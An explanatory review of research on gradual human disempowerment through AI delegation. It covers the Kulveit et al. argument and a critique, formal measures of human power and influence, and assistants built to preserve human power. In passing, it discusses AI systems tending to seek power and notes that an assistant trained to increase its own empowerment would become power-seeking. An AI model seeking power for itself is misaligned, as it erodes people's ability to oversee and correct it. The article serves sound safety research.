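# Technical research directions against the gradual loss of human oversight through delegation to AI

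## Why can human oversight be lost even if every AI system is aligned?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society through many small steps of AI adoption, without a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish this danger from the two that dominate research on AI risk: people misusing AI, for example to build weapons, and AI systems turning against their developers and abruptly seizing power. Researchers mostly address the second danger through single-system alignment, which means making one AI system do what its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if this work succeeds, people could end up with little say over the economy, the state and their culture.

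A hypothetical bank shows how this can happen. The bank first has an AI system screen loan applications, because the system is faster than the staff and predicts defaults better. A loan officer still signs each decision. When appeals from rejected applicants pile up, the bank hands those to AI as well, which cuts the wait for an answer from weeks to minutes. Later, the committee that writes the bank's lending policy starts asking the system for drafts, because the system has processed every application, default and appeal, and the committee members have not. The members change a little less in each new draft. Nobody at the bank has made a foolish decision, and no system has disobeyed anyone. Yet a rejected applicant can no longer reach anyone who knows the reason, and the committee that can change the rules depends on the system to learn how they work.

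A loan officer who signs off on a decision already has less control over it than the signature suggests. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader describes a credit officer who approves the final decision after software has determined which evidence deserves attention and which option comes first. The officer still has the authority to choose, but has lost much of the influence over how the choice was shaped.

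Each of the bank's steps is an act of delegation, meaning that it gives an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise handle. The bank gave up different things at different steps. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, which laws and standards tend to blur. Control covers the technical and operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent failures, such as a hard cap on loan size or an officer who can stop a payment. Oversight either happens after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, repair them, or create incentives to avoid the next one. Manheim and Homewood count the right to appeal an automated judgment to a human reviewer as oversight. On their definitions, the bank gave up some control when it automated screening, and gave up oversight when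 it automated appeals and then policy.

The two depend on each other. A reviewer who spots a bad pattern can prevent the next failure only if someone has the means to intervene, and Manheim and Homewood add that a reviewer who does not understand the system will not spot the pattern. Some organisations put a person "in the loop" only to satisfy a formal requirement, in a process that leaves no room for that person's judgment. Human oversight in the full sense therefore requires people who review what AI systems do and have the knowledge and authority to correct or stop them.

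### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with systems much larger than a single bank. They study societal systems, which are large human arrangements, such as the economy, a state or a culture, that shape collective outcomes. They start by observing that these systems serve people tolerably well, without claiming that they do so completely or justly. They use the word "alignment" here too, calling a societal system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. They then ask what maintains this alignment, and find two mechanisms.

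Explicit alignment consists of things people do on purpose to steer a system, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment arises without deliberate steering, because the system needs human labour and thought to run, so whoever runs it has to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more and is harder to notice, since nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

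The economy is the clearest example. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. People earn money because others need their work, and their spending directs production. States have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following Charles Tilly, a historian of state formation, argue that this need drove rulers towards more inclusive institutions, because a government that wanted educated workers and motivated troops had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. The constraint is looser in culture. Ideas have always spread through people, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear too.

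If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both mechanisms weaken. A strike costs an employer little when software can do the work, and a boycott hurts less when the boycotters have little money to withhold. Elections may continue while politicians ask AI what to legislate, how to word it, and even what the existing law is. A state that draws its revenue from the profits of AI companies also has less to lose by neglecting its citizens' schooling or ignoring their complaints. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", countries whose governments rely on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their populations. This analogy is the closest the argument comes to a real-world test, but it is imperfect in both directions. Oil states still need human soldiers and clerks, which an AI-run state might not, and they tell us little about how an established democracy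 would behave if its tax base changed.

AI may also make existing faults worse. Markets and governments already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI systems that pursue those rewards more effectively than people do will produce more of the harm. Nothing in this requires an AI system to disobey. The bank's software does what the bank wants. The trouble is that the bank, and every other institution in the same position, has less and less need of the people it affects. (Whether AI advisers loyal to ordinary users would help them out of this position is a separate dispute.)

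Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions keep delegating to AI because competition puts those that stop at a disadvantage. A firm that insists on strict human oversight moves more slowly than a rival that does not, and oversight becomes more expensive as AI work grows faster and more complex. Training a credit analyst takes years, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for people, but face few equivalent costs for software. Once firms and students believe that a job will disappear, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes automation even more attractive. Governments face military and economic rivals, and some rulers will also like that an AI official builds no power base of its own.

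Much of this argument depends on how much human work AI can replace. Earlier machines also replaced workers, and people moved into new and often better jobs. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, reply that past technologies automated narrow tasks and left the more complex ones to people, while AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. The argument is much weaker if people keep doing a large class of indispensable work, because implicit alignment would survive through that work. Without such work, the new jobs that followed earlier automation give little reason for reassurance.

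### How losses spread, and how far they could go

The checks that societal systems place on each other may not preserve human oversight. The state regulates the market, voters hold the state accountable, and public opinion restrains both. Kulveit and colleagues accept that these links exist but see nothing in them that favours human interests. The tobacco industry used its profits to shape policy and cultural attitudes for decades, and companies that gain from replacing people could do the same.

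Fixing a problem in one part of society can also create one in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. The policy solves poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer needs their taxes. They have to rely on its continued goodwill at a time when it has its own reasons to automate. Similarly, a government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they may see and say. This part of the argument is stronger than the general warning about feedback loops because it identifies a drawback of the remedy many people would try first.

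Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. The economy grows, services improve, and crime falls, but a rising portion of economic activity serves ends that no person chose. As a cultural comparison, the researchers cite many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because firms stop making goods for customers with little money. The researchers think the process could plausibly end in human extinction, but they give no probability or date of their own.

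The relative form is hard to recognise from ordinary statistics. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before automation is complete. Good wage figures would therefore be weak evidence that nothing is wrong. This also makes the argument hard to test, because it is consistent with both prosperity and decline. Owning shares in AI companies may not help people much either. They would still receive income, but Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

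### How much people already delegate

AI research offers one of the clearest current records of delegation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, completed without help 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Results vary a great deal by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate at checking on training runs but a 75% failure rate at writing the code that runs finished models.

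OpenAI has delegated far fewer decisions about direction to AI. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company wrote that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In the invented bank, this would correspond to automating much of the screening but keeping the policy committee.

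Ordinary companies show a similar pattern at an earlier stage. Armstrong and Shah led a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing (*Humans in the Loop*, 2026). Where these companies deployed generative AI, workers moved from carrying out a process to supervising it. For example, doctors at the hospital network Mass General Brigham tried a tool that drafted replies to patients' messages, which the doctors then edited. The companies used AI for particular tasks rather than whole jobs, and the study found no consistent effect on the skills workers needed. The interviews took place between 2023 and 2025 (MIT Sloan, *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*), so they mostly describe tools much weaker than today's.

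One company in the MIT study closely resembles the invented bank. Employees of a large insurer, which Armstrong and Shah call Lambda, proposed more than 300 uses of generative AI in 2023, and around thirty went live. A committee reviewed proposals for their financial impact and for their fit with regulations and the company's AI principles. A committee can follow this careful procedure faithfully and still never consider how thirty approved uses together affect the company, because it reviews each proposal separately.

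More recently, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use the firm's AI model, Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. As customers of an AI company, they are likely to be more enthusiastic about AI than most. Still, one would expect gradual replacement to appear as reduced hiring, since a firm can come to need fewer people without dismissing anyone. None of these figures measures influence, and a supervisor of ten AI agents may well have more say over outcomes than a clerk had.

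### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, presents the fullest challenge to this picture in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). Jedlička criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' account and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many moderate harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both accounts treat society as passive, describing feedback that makes matters worse but omitting feedback that would slow or reverse the process.

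Jedlička fills the gap with mechanisms from the social sciences. People act on what they believe is coming, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could likewise produce a reaction long before AI has replaced most workers. Beliefs can also lead to organised action. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than weavers could. Jedlička also thinks a uniform worldwide slide looks unlikely, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does and China's government keeps tighter control over deployment. The "social singularity" of the title is the moment when responses to anticipated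 AI become strong enough to redirect the technology.

Some of this criticism is mistaken, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they do discuss protest and revolution. They argue that companies would use their growing economic power to shape policy and opinion, and that AI surveillance and policing could let a state put down unrest before it mattered. Jedlička acknowledges the policing argument but considers it peripheral to their account. That is fair, since Kulveit and colleagues give conflict a few paragraphs and never work out who would fight whom, or when.

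The historical cases also show the limits of resistance. Striking screenwriters have leverage because studios need scripts, and the machine-breakers lived in a country that still needed their labour and their sons as soldiers. Resistance of this kind depends on implicit alignment, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to erode. If they are right, negative feedback is strongest early, while people are still needed, and fades afterwards. Jedlička also notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Conflict makes the loss of human influence less smooth, but it does not ensure that people end up with more influence.

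Differences between countries are the better objection, because Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual loss as global and permanent, and a few large countries that kept people in charge would refute that. The main disagreement is over whether countries could do this and stay competitive. Kulveit and colleagues fear that those that try will fall behind, and that the most powerful economies will belong to the most disempowered populations. Neither they nor Jedlička estimate how much a country would lose economically through restraint. The MIT study gives Jedlička some support, since Armstrong and Shah found that employers varied widely in how they chose to use AI and concluded that employers have real discretion. However, they observed firms at a stage when few had yet fallen behind a competitor for choosing differently.

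Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that some paths may end in the kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The critique makes a quiet, uniform and irreversible slide look like one of several possibilities, and a less likely one than the 2025 paper suggests. But it does little to weaken the claim that institutions become less responsive to people they no longer need, or the case for acting while resistance can still have some effect.

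### Four kinds of response

Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They sort the partial measures into four groups.

Measurement comes first because prosperity can hide a loss of human oversight. "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking the share of GDP that AI produces as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the amount of money that AI spends without supervision. For culture, it suggests comparing how much widely read or watched material comes from people and how much from AI. For politics, one candidate is the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still follow it. The paper leaves open which thresholds should cause alarm, and how to tell AI that extends a person's abilities from AI that displaces the person's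 influence. For example, an AI risk score could do either for a loan officer.

Limiting AI influence is the most familiar approach. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, or tax AI revenue and use the money to support human participation in important sectors. In the bank's case, a law might require that a person hear every appeal. Such rules usually sacrifice some value, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them. The bank could formally comply by hiring someone to confirm whatever the software recommends. Such rules also work poorly if only some countries adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps.

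Proposals to strengthen human influence aim to make people more effective rather than to restrict AI. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, requirements that AI output be understandable to people, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates, which are AI systems that argue, bargain or vote on behalf of a particular person or group. An AI delegate might let a refused applicant contest the bank's decision as quickly as the bank can act. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that a direct democracy could leave the state more exposed to AI's effects on culture, and thus on what voters come to want.

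System-wide alignment is the most ambitious of the four responses and the least developed. It would try to align a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems, drawing on fields such as ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. Kulveit and colleagues call for fundamental research here and admit that there is not yet a compelling picture of a society that uses highly capable AI throughout and still leaves people with meaningful influence. The other three responses ultimately depend on such a picture, because a regulator who measures or caps the bank's reliance on AI needs some idea of how much reliance is acceptable.

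## How can one person's influence over outcomes be measured?

To find out whether anyone at a hypothetical bank still decides on loans, a regulator could start with one officer and one recommendation. Suppose the officer may override the software at any time but follows it 99 times in 100, whether it recommends approval or refusal. The same application then has a 99% chance of approval if the software recommends approving it and a 1% chance if the software recommends refusing it, a difference of 98 percentage points. If the bank removed the officer and let the software decide alone, only one decision in a hundred would change.

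The officer still has authority over every application, and so holds much more power than they exercise. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make a similar distinction using football. A player with the ball could send it in many directions, but a player who wants to score and is in front of an open goal has only one real option. Similarly, an officer who exercises little power hasn't necessarily lost it, and may follow the software because its recommendations are good.

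The bank's ordinary records would not distinguish an officer who defers to the software from one who reads every file and independently reaches the same verdict, because both agree with the software 99 times in 100. Distinguishing them requires changing the recommendation while keeping the application the same, which would barely affect the second officer's decisions.

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish a person's assigned role from that person's causal contribution to the outcome. They measure the contribution with entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. At the bank, if the software recommends approval half the time, the outcome of an application carries 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the recommendation is known, only 0.08 bits remain, and the officer can account for no more than that. Even this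 may overstate the officer's influence, because clicking the wrong button once in a hundred cases leaves as much uncertainty as catching one bad recommendation in a hundred.

Douer and Meyer applied their model to autonomous weapons and found that the human share was often low even when people kept major functions. They concluded that promises to keep humans "in the loop" are misleading. In a laboratory follow-up, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the model predicted both how much people contributed when they worked with an automated aid and how responsible they felt. A later version of the model, in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), scores a single past decision from 0 to 1. It compares the person's actual judgment with the judgments that their own information and the system's information would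 each have produced alone.

Other researchers draw the causal routes explicitly. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) models a common arrangement in which the software decides alone when it is confident and passes only uncertain cases to a person. If the bank sent a fifth of its applications to the officer this way, and the officer still overrode one in a hundred of them, human review would change two decisions in a thousand. Effects can also travel through other people and machines. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) considers a clinician and an AI assistant who treat a patient over time. It divides the effect of one action into the parts that come through each agent's later behaviour and the part that comes through changes in the patient's condition. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) shows that observations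 alone generally cannot determine such a split without a further assumption about how chance affects outcomes.

### Counting the effects a person can have

These methods start from a decision someone has already defined. Researchers most often use empowerment to measure what a person could bring about more generally. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* as a universal measure of an agent's control. They had noticed that very different advantages, such as money for a person or social rank for a chimpanzee, all give their owner more options. Counting available actions would not measure these options accurately, since several actions may have the same result.

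Klyubin and colleagues borrowed their solution from the theory of communication. They treat an action as a message that the agent sends into the world, and what the agent later perceives as the message received. Mutual information, written I(A; S), is the number of bits that the later perception S reveals about the action A. It depends on how often the agent picks each action, so they take the highest value that any pattern of choices could produce. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity:

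Empowerment = max I(A; S), taken over all ways of choosing A.

Suppose a person has four possible actions. If each leads for certain to a different state, an observer can tell from the resulting state which action the person took, and empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the four actions lead to only two states, empowerment is 1 bit. If they all lead to the same state, it is 0. An applicant who can phone, write, visit a branch or use an app, but gets the same automated refusal each time, therefore has zero empowerment.

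Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never notices any consequence, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The pattern of choices that reaches the maximum is used only to calculate empowerment, and Salge, Glackin and Polani note in their introduction to *Empowerment* (2013) that an agent driven by empowerment would act differently. Empowerment therefore measures how much power a person has, regardless of how they use it.

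Knowledge can raise an agent's empowerment. Wilson and colleagues simulated a maze in which an agent can go left, go right or first consult a cue. One side holds cheese and the other an electric shock, and the agent cannot leave either side once it has entered. Before the agent consults the cue, left and right offer the same even gamble, so it has only two distinguishable options and 1 bit of empowerment. Afterwards it has three options, or 1.585 bits. Once it enters either side, it has 0 bits. These figures measure what Wilson and colleagues call subjective empowerment, which is based on the agent's beliefs about what its actions do, while objective empowerment is based on their actual effects. The researchers would prefer to measure what an agent can really do, given its errors and preferences, but say they have no workable definition of this.

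The most serious weakness of empowerment is that it takes no account of what anyone wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. In the first arrangement, the person controls seven switches that have no effect on any of the goals. At each move the person can flip one switch or wait, which gives eight options, or 3 bits, so the three moves give 9 bits. In the second arrangement, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any one of the four goals. The person can reach one goal at one of the three moves, or none at all, which gives 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits (log₂ 13). A designer who ranked the arrangements by empowerment would therefore choose the first, even though its switches don't help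 the person reach any goal.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals into the definition. They wanted to know whether AI systems with many different objectives would tend to seek power, but their measure, which they write as POWER, applies to any agent. They represent a goal as a reward for each state of the world, draw many such goals at random, and average how well the agent could do on each with the best possible plan:

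POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can never leave its current state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, while one that can settle permanently in either of two states has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

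POWER depends on which goals one considers likely. If the only possible goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues also point out that the best possible plan may be one that nobody could find. For example, every lottery player could win by picking the right numbers, but it would be odd to call every player powerful. They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the plans an agent actually knows.

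Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build their measure of goal-attainment power around realistic behaviour from the start. They define a goal as a set of states in which a person would consider it met, and ask how likely the person would be to get there by trying. The answer is a capability C between 0 and 1. It equals 1 if the goal is already met and 0 if events have ended without it. Otherwise,

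C(now) = γ × average of C(next state).

The average uses a model of how this person pursues this goal, including their mistakes. C, the capability for a goal, is the probability of reaching it, discounted by a factor of γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, C is about 0.73 for a goal that the person will certainly reach in three steps. The calculation covers every goal on the list, so it doesn't require knowing which one the person has.

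Heitzig and Potham then combine the capabilities into one person's power:

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all goals).

This formula follows from seven axioms. Four of them require power to be a sum of separate terms, one for each goal. Under these four, renaming the goals must not change power, and raising any capability must raise power without sudden jumps. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which one ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal must change nothing.

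Two further axioms together require each term to be C raised to an exponent ζ (zeta) greater than 1. One is a preference for reliability, meaning that power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. The other requires that delaying every goal equally leaves the ranking of situations unchanged. The final axiom requires power to add up across unrelated situations. If a person wants one thing in each of two such situations, the chance of getting both is the product of the separate chances. Summing over all pairs of goals therefore gives the product of the two situations' sums, and only a logarithm turns that product into a sum.

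C itself is less firmly justified. Heitzig and Potham's axioms for capability allow many formulas, and they say they chose the discounted probability because it was the simplest. They also argue for ζ = 2 on grounds of symmetry. With this value, a person scores as far below zero when chance alone picks one of k outcomes as they score above zero when they fully control the k outcomes.

In the table, each possible outcome is one goal. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. A person who can reach each of four outcomes with probability ½ has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

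| Situation | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|
| Four actions, each with its own certain outcome | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Four actions that lead to two certain outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One certain outcome, whatever the person does | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four equally likely outcomes, whatever the person does | 0 bits | −2 bits |

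(In their main definition, Heitzig and Potham require that the present situation always satisfies some goal, which keeps scores from falling below zero. The table leaves that goal out.)

The preference for reliability is open to dispute. For example, an applicant might have a 50% chance of getting a mortgage if they try for one, and the same chance with a business loan. If the bank changes its rules so that the chances become 90% for the mortgage and 10% for the business loan, the applicant's power rises from −1 to about −0.3 bits, even though many people would say their options had narrowed.

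### What the scores depend on

Heitzig and Potham's measure handles human error better than its predecessors. They consider a person who chooses from a menu and sometimes picks the wrong item, more often as the menu grows. The parameter β describes how reliably the person chooses, and power is greatest with about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1) options, or roughly six when β = 2 and ζ = 2. This person has 1.1 bits of power with a menu of six but only 0.6 with a menu of twenty, whereas empowerment rises from 2.6 to 4.3 bits. However, someone has to estimate β, and a bank that overestimated its customers' patience with forms could report that they have more power than they do.

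The list of goals matters at least as much. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that it can distort the result, because one goal may appear in many variations while another appears once. Suppose the bank lets customers choose among 64 card designs but gives them no say over whether they get a loan. If each design counts as a goal, the customers have 6 bits of power, while control over the loan decision would be worth only one. Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But then every setting of the useless switchboard also becomes a goal, and the objection to empowerment applies again. The mathematics cannot determine which outcomes matter to people, so someone has to judge that.

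All three measures also need a world model, which describes what would follow from each action. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training this model or choosing its level of detail could produce convenient but inaccurate results, which they call "wishful thinking". For example, a bank's model might show that most appeals succeed if applicants send the right documents, even though few applicants could find out which documents to send.

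An online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, makes a related objection with a thought experiment in which an AI system gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining what the buttons do. The person has enormous influence over what happens next but no way to get what they want.

The objection holds against objective empowerment. If the remote has 1,024 buttons with different effects, its owner has 10 bits whether or not the buttons have labels. Basic POWER fails too, because the best possible plan always includes the right button. Goal-attainment power can pass the test. A person who presses buttons blindly reaches each of the 1,024 outcomes with probability 1/1,024, which gives −10 bits. Correct labels raise the score to +10 bits. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and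 Potham modelled people as expecting the worst from a machine unless it had committed to something better, partly so that a machine would gain by labelling its buttons properly.

This defence holds only if the model of the person includes what they don't know. A modeller who assumes that people know what the buttons do will get +10 bits for the unlabelled remote as well. The model should also allow for learning, since a person who can safely try a few buttons soon finds out what they do.

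Wrong labels cause a different problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that gives people what they want 90% of the time, then swap the results of its two choices. The chance of success falls to zero, but the information shared between goals and results stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer can still work out from the result what the person wanted. Any measure that checks only whether people's choices make a difference would not detect the fall in success.

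### Measuring a real institution

Nobody can list every state of a bank, let alone of an economy, and simulation research is only beginning to move beyond small environments. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that most earlier work on empowerment used environments small enough to write out as tables. They estimate empowerment by the number of skills an agent can carry out from its current state, and their agents learned to build a house in the survival game Crafter. Empowerment is harder to estimate in a lending department, because staff and customers change their behaviour in response to each other and to the software.

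The causal influence of a recommendation is probably the easiest quantity to measure. The bank could randomly vary what officers see on a sample of applications, with a second check before any decision takes effect. But *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a judge's decision in one case can depend on earlier cases. Similarly, an officer who notices several strange recommendations may stop trusting the software, and the experiment would then understate its usual influence. A full calculation in Douer and Meyer's model requires joint probabilities for everything the human and the machine observe and do, and it assumes that these probabilities stay stable over time. Douer and Meyer advise caution where that assumption fails, but expect that testing different inputs would still show roughly how much a person contributes.

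Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use records of past interactions to estimate a minimum for how much outcomes reflect what people wanted. They take the average number of listed goals that an interaction satisfies, intended or not, and divide it by the total number of listed goals. This gives the rate at which people would achieve their intended goals by chance. The gap between that rate and the actual success rate determines the minimum.

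Suppose the bank asks applicants at the start which of four things they want, and each case ends with exactly one of the four. Chance alone would satisfy 25% of applicants. If 90% get what they asked for, the minimum is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If automation later cuts the success rate to 40%, the minimum drops to 0.08 bits. A regulator could track this figure from year to year without building a model of the whole bank, but the success rate has to appear beside it. A bank that always gave applicants something other than what they requested would score 0.42 bits, well above the bank that satisfies 40% of them, because its outcomes would still depend on what people wanted.

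Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have tested their chain of measures only on simulated choices. Across 50,000 random situations the scores tended to rise and fall together, but empowerment and the information that outcomes carry about goals were highest in the same situation only 58% of the time. The researchers recommend their record-based figure for monitoring but advise against rewarding a system for improving it, since that would corrupt the measurement. This caution is somewhat relevant to Heitzig and Potham's larger plan to add up many people's power and make the total an AI system's objective.

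Records also leave out people who have given up. If applicants learn that appeals are hopeless and stop making them, the success rate among the remaining cases may rise while people's power declines. Accounting for those who gave up requires the full capability C, and therefore a model of how people who never applied would have fared.

Goal-attainment power takes the list of goals as given, but software may also influence what people ask for. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) uses records of people working with AI to score how far each contribution introduced, changed or supported each requirement of the task, then totals the scores for the human and for the AI. At the bank, this could show whether an applicant came in wanting a ten-year loan or settled on one after the software suggested it.

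## What would an AI built to preserve human power do?

The measures above would let a regulator check a bank's software from outside. Some researchers want to build such a measure into the software, so that an AI system chooses its actions for their effect on human power. At the bank, such a system would look for actions, such as explaining a refusal or keeping a decision open to appeal, that let customers and staff get more of the things they might want. It would not aim to predict defaults or save money.

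### Helping without guessing the goal

The idea comes from robotics. An assistive robot usually has to infer what a person wants, and a wrong guess can make its help useless or harmful. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the robot increase the person's empowerment instead. In one example, a robot works out that opening two particular doors would give a person more control, without knowing where the person is going. The paper also reports a user study in which people shared control of a simulated system with such an assistant. The method could not outperform an assistant that already knew the person's goal, so it is useful when goals are hard to infer.

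Early methods estimated empowerment by trying random sequences of actions and checking how widely the results varied, which works only in very simple worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) trains one model to predict the future from the situation and the actions of both human and robot, and another to predict it without the human's action. The robot is rewarded according to how much including the human's action improves the prediction, which indicates how much that action affects what happens. The method measures "effective empowerment", the influence people have when they behave as they normally do, rather than the most they could have.

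This assistant helped its partner, a program that imitated human players, score 91 points in a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked. The partner scored 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 5 with the 2020 method. Myers and colleagues also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward, but the proof assumes that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. If people care about some states far more than others, the guarantee no longer holds, and a robot could again add useless switches.

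Myers and colleagues name two further risks. An assistant that valued options for their own sake might hinder a couple who wanted a child, because parents have fewer choices of holiday, for example. Someone also has to decide whom the system empowers. With the sign of its objective reversed, the system would reduce a chosen person's power, and a politician could use it against opponents.

### Language models that stop at decisions

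*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and undo. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the predictable parts and stops where the programmer has a real choice.

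The training method needs only finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each stretch of the text that follows. It then picks the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to write that stretch and stop. The mathematical link to empowerment is loose. The influence of a person's next action cannot exceed the uncertainty about that action, so a highly predictable action has little influence, and the assistant may as well perform it.

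Eighteen people tried the assistant on programming problems, alongside an ordinary one whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Seventy-eight percent preferred the new one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the ordinary assistant, and they were roughly half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, up from 6.2%, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. In a larger test with a simulated programmer, the method more than doubled the share of problems solved with one of the assistant models, compared with the best alternative. All the problems came from programming competitions, and Ellis and colleagues leave everyday software to future work.

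The study shows that people like an assistant that stops at the right time, but it did not measure whether they had more influence over the finished program. Predictability is also a risky basis for choosing which decisions someone can give up. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could take an action automatically whenever the human would predictably take it. The loan officer who follows the software 99 times in 100 is very predictable. At the 80% threshold used in the researchers' simulations, an assistant could settle 22 files in a row before it had to stop for the officer. Those files could easily include the one in a hundred where the officer would have objected. Applied this way, the method would speed up delegation at the bank.

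*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the same mathematics to AI agents instead of people, to estimate how capable the agents are. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment would produce a power-seeking agent.

### Adding up many people's power

An assistant with one user can ignore everyone else, but a bank's software affects thousands of people whose interests conflict. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine the individual power scores I, which count the goals each person could reliably attain, into one total:

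P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people).

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total favours the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a sum of ¼ + ¼, so P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the sum is 1/16 + 1, and P falls to about −0.09, although the two still have 4 bits between them.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms, as they did for individual power. One axiom requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the stronger person remains at least as strong as the weaker one. Another requires that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, which prevents a few people's enormous power from hiding everyone else's loss.

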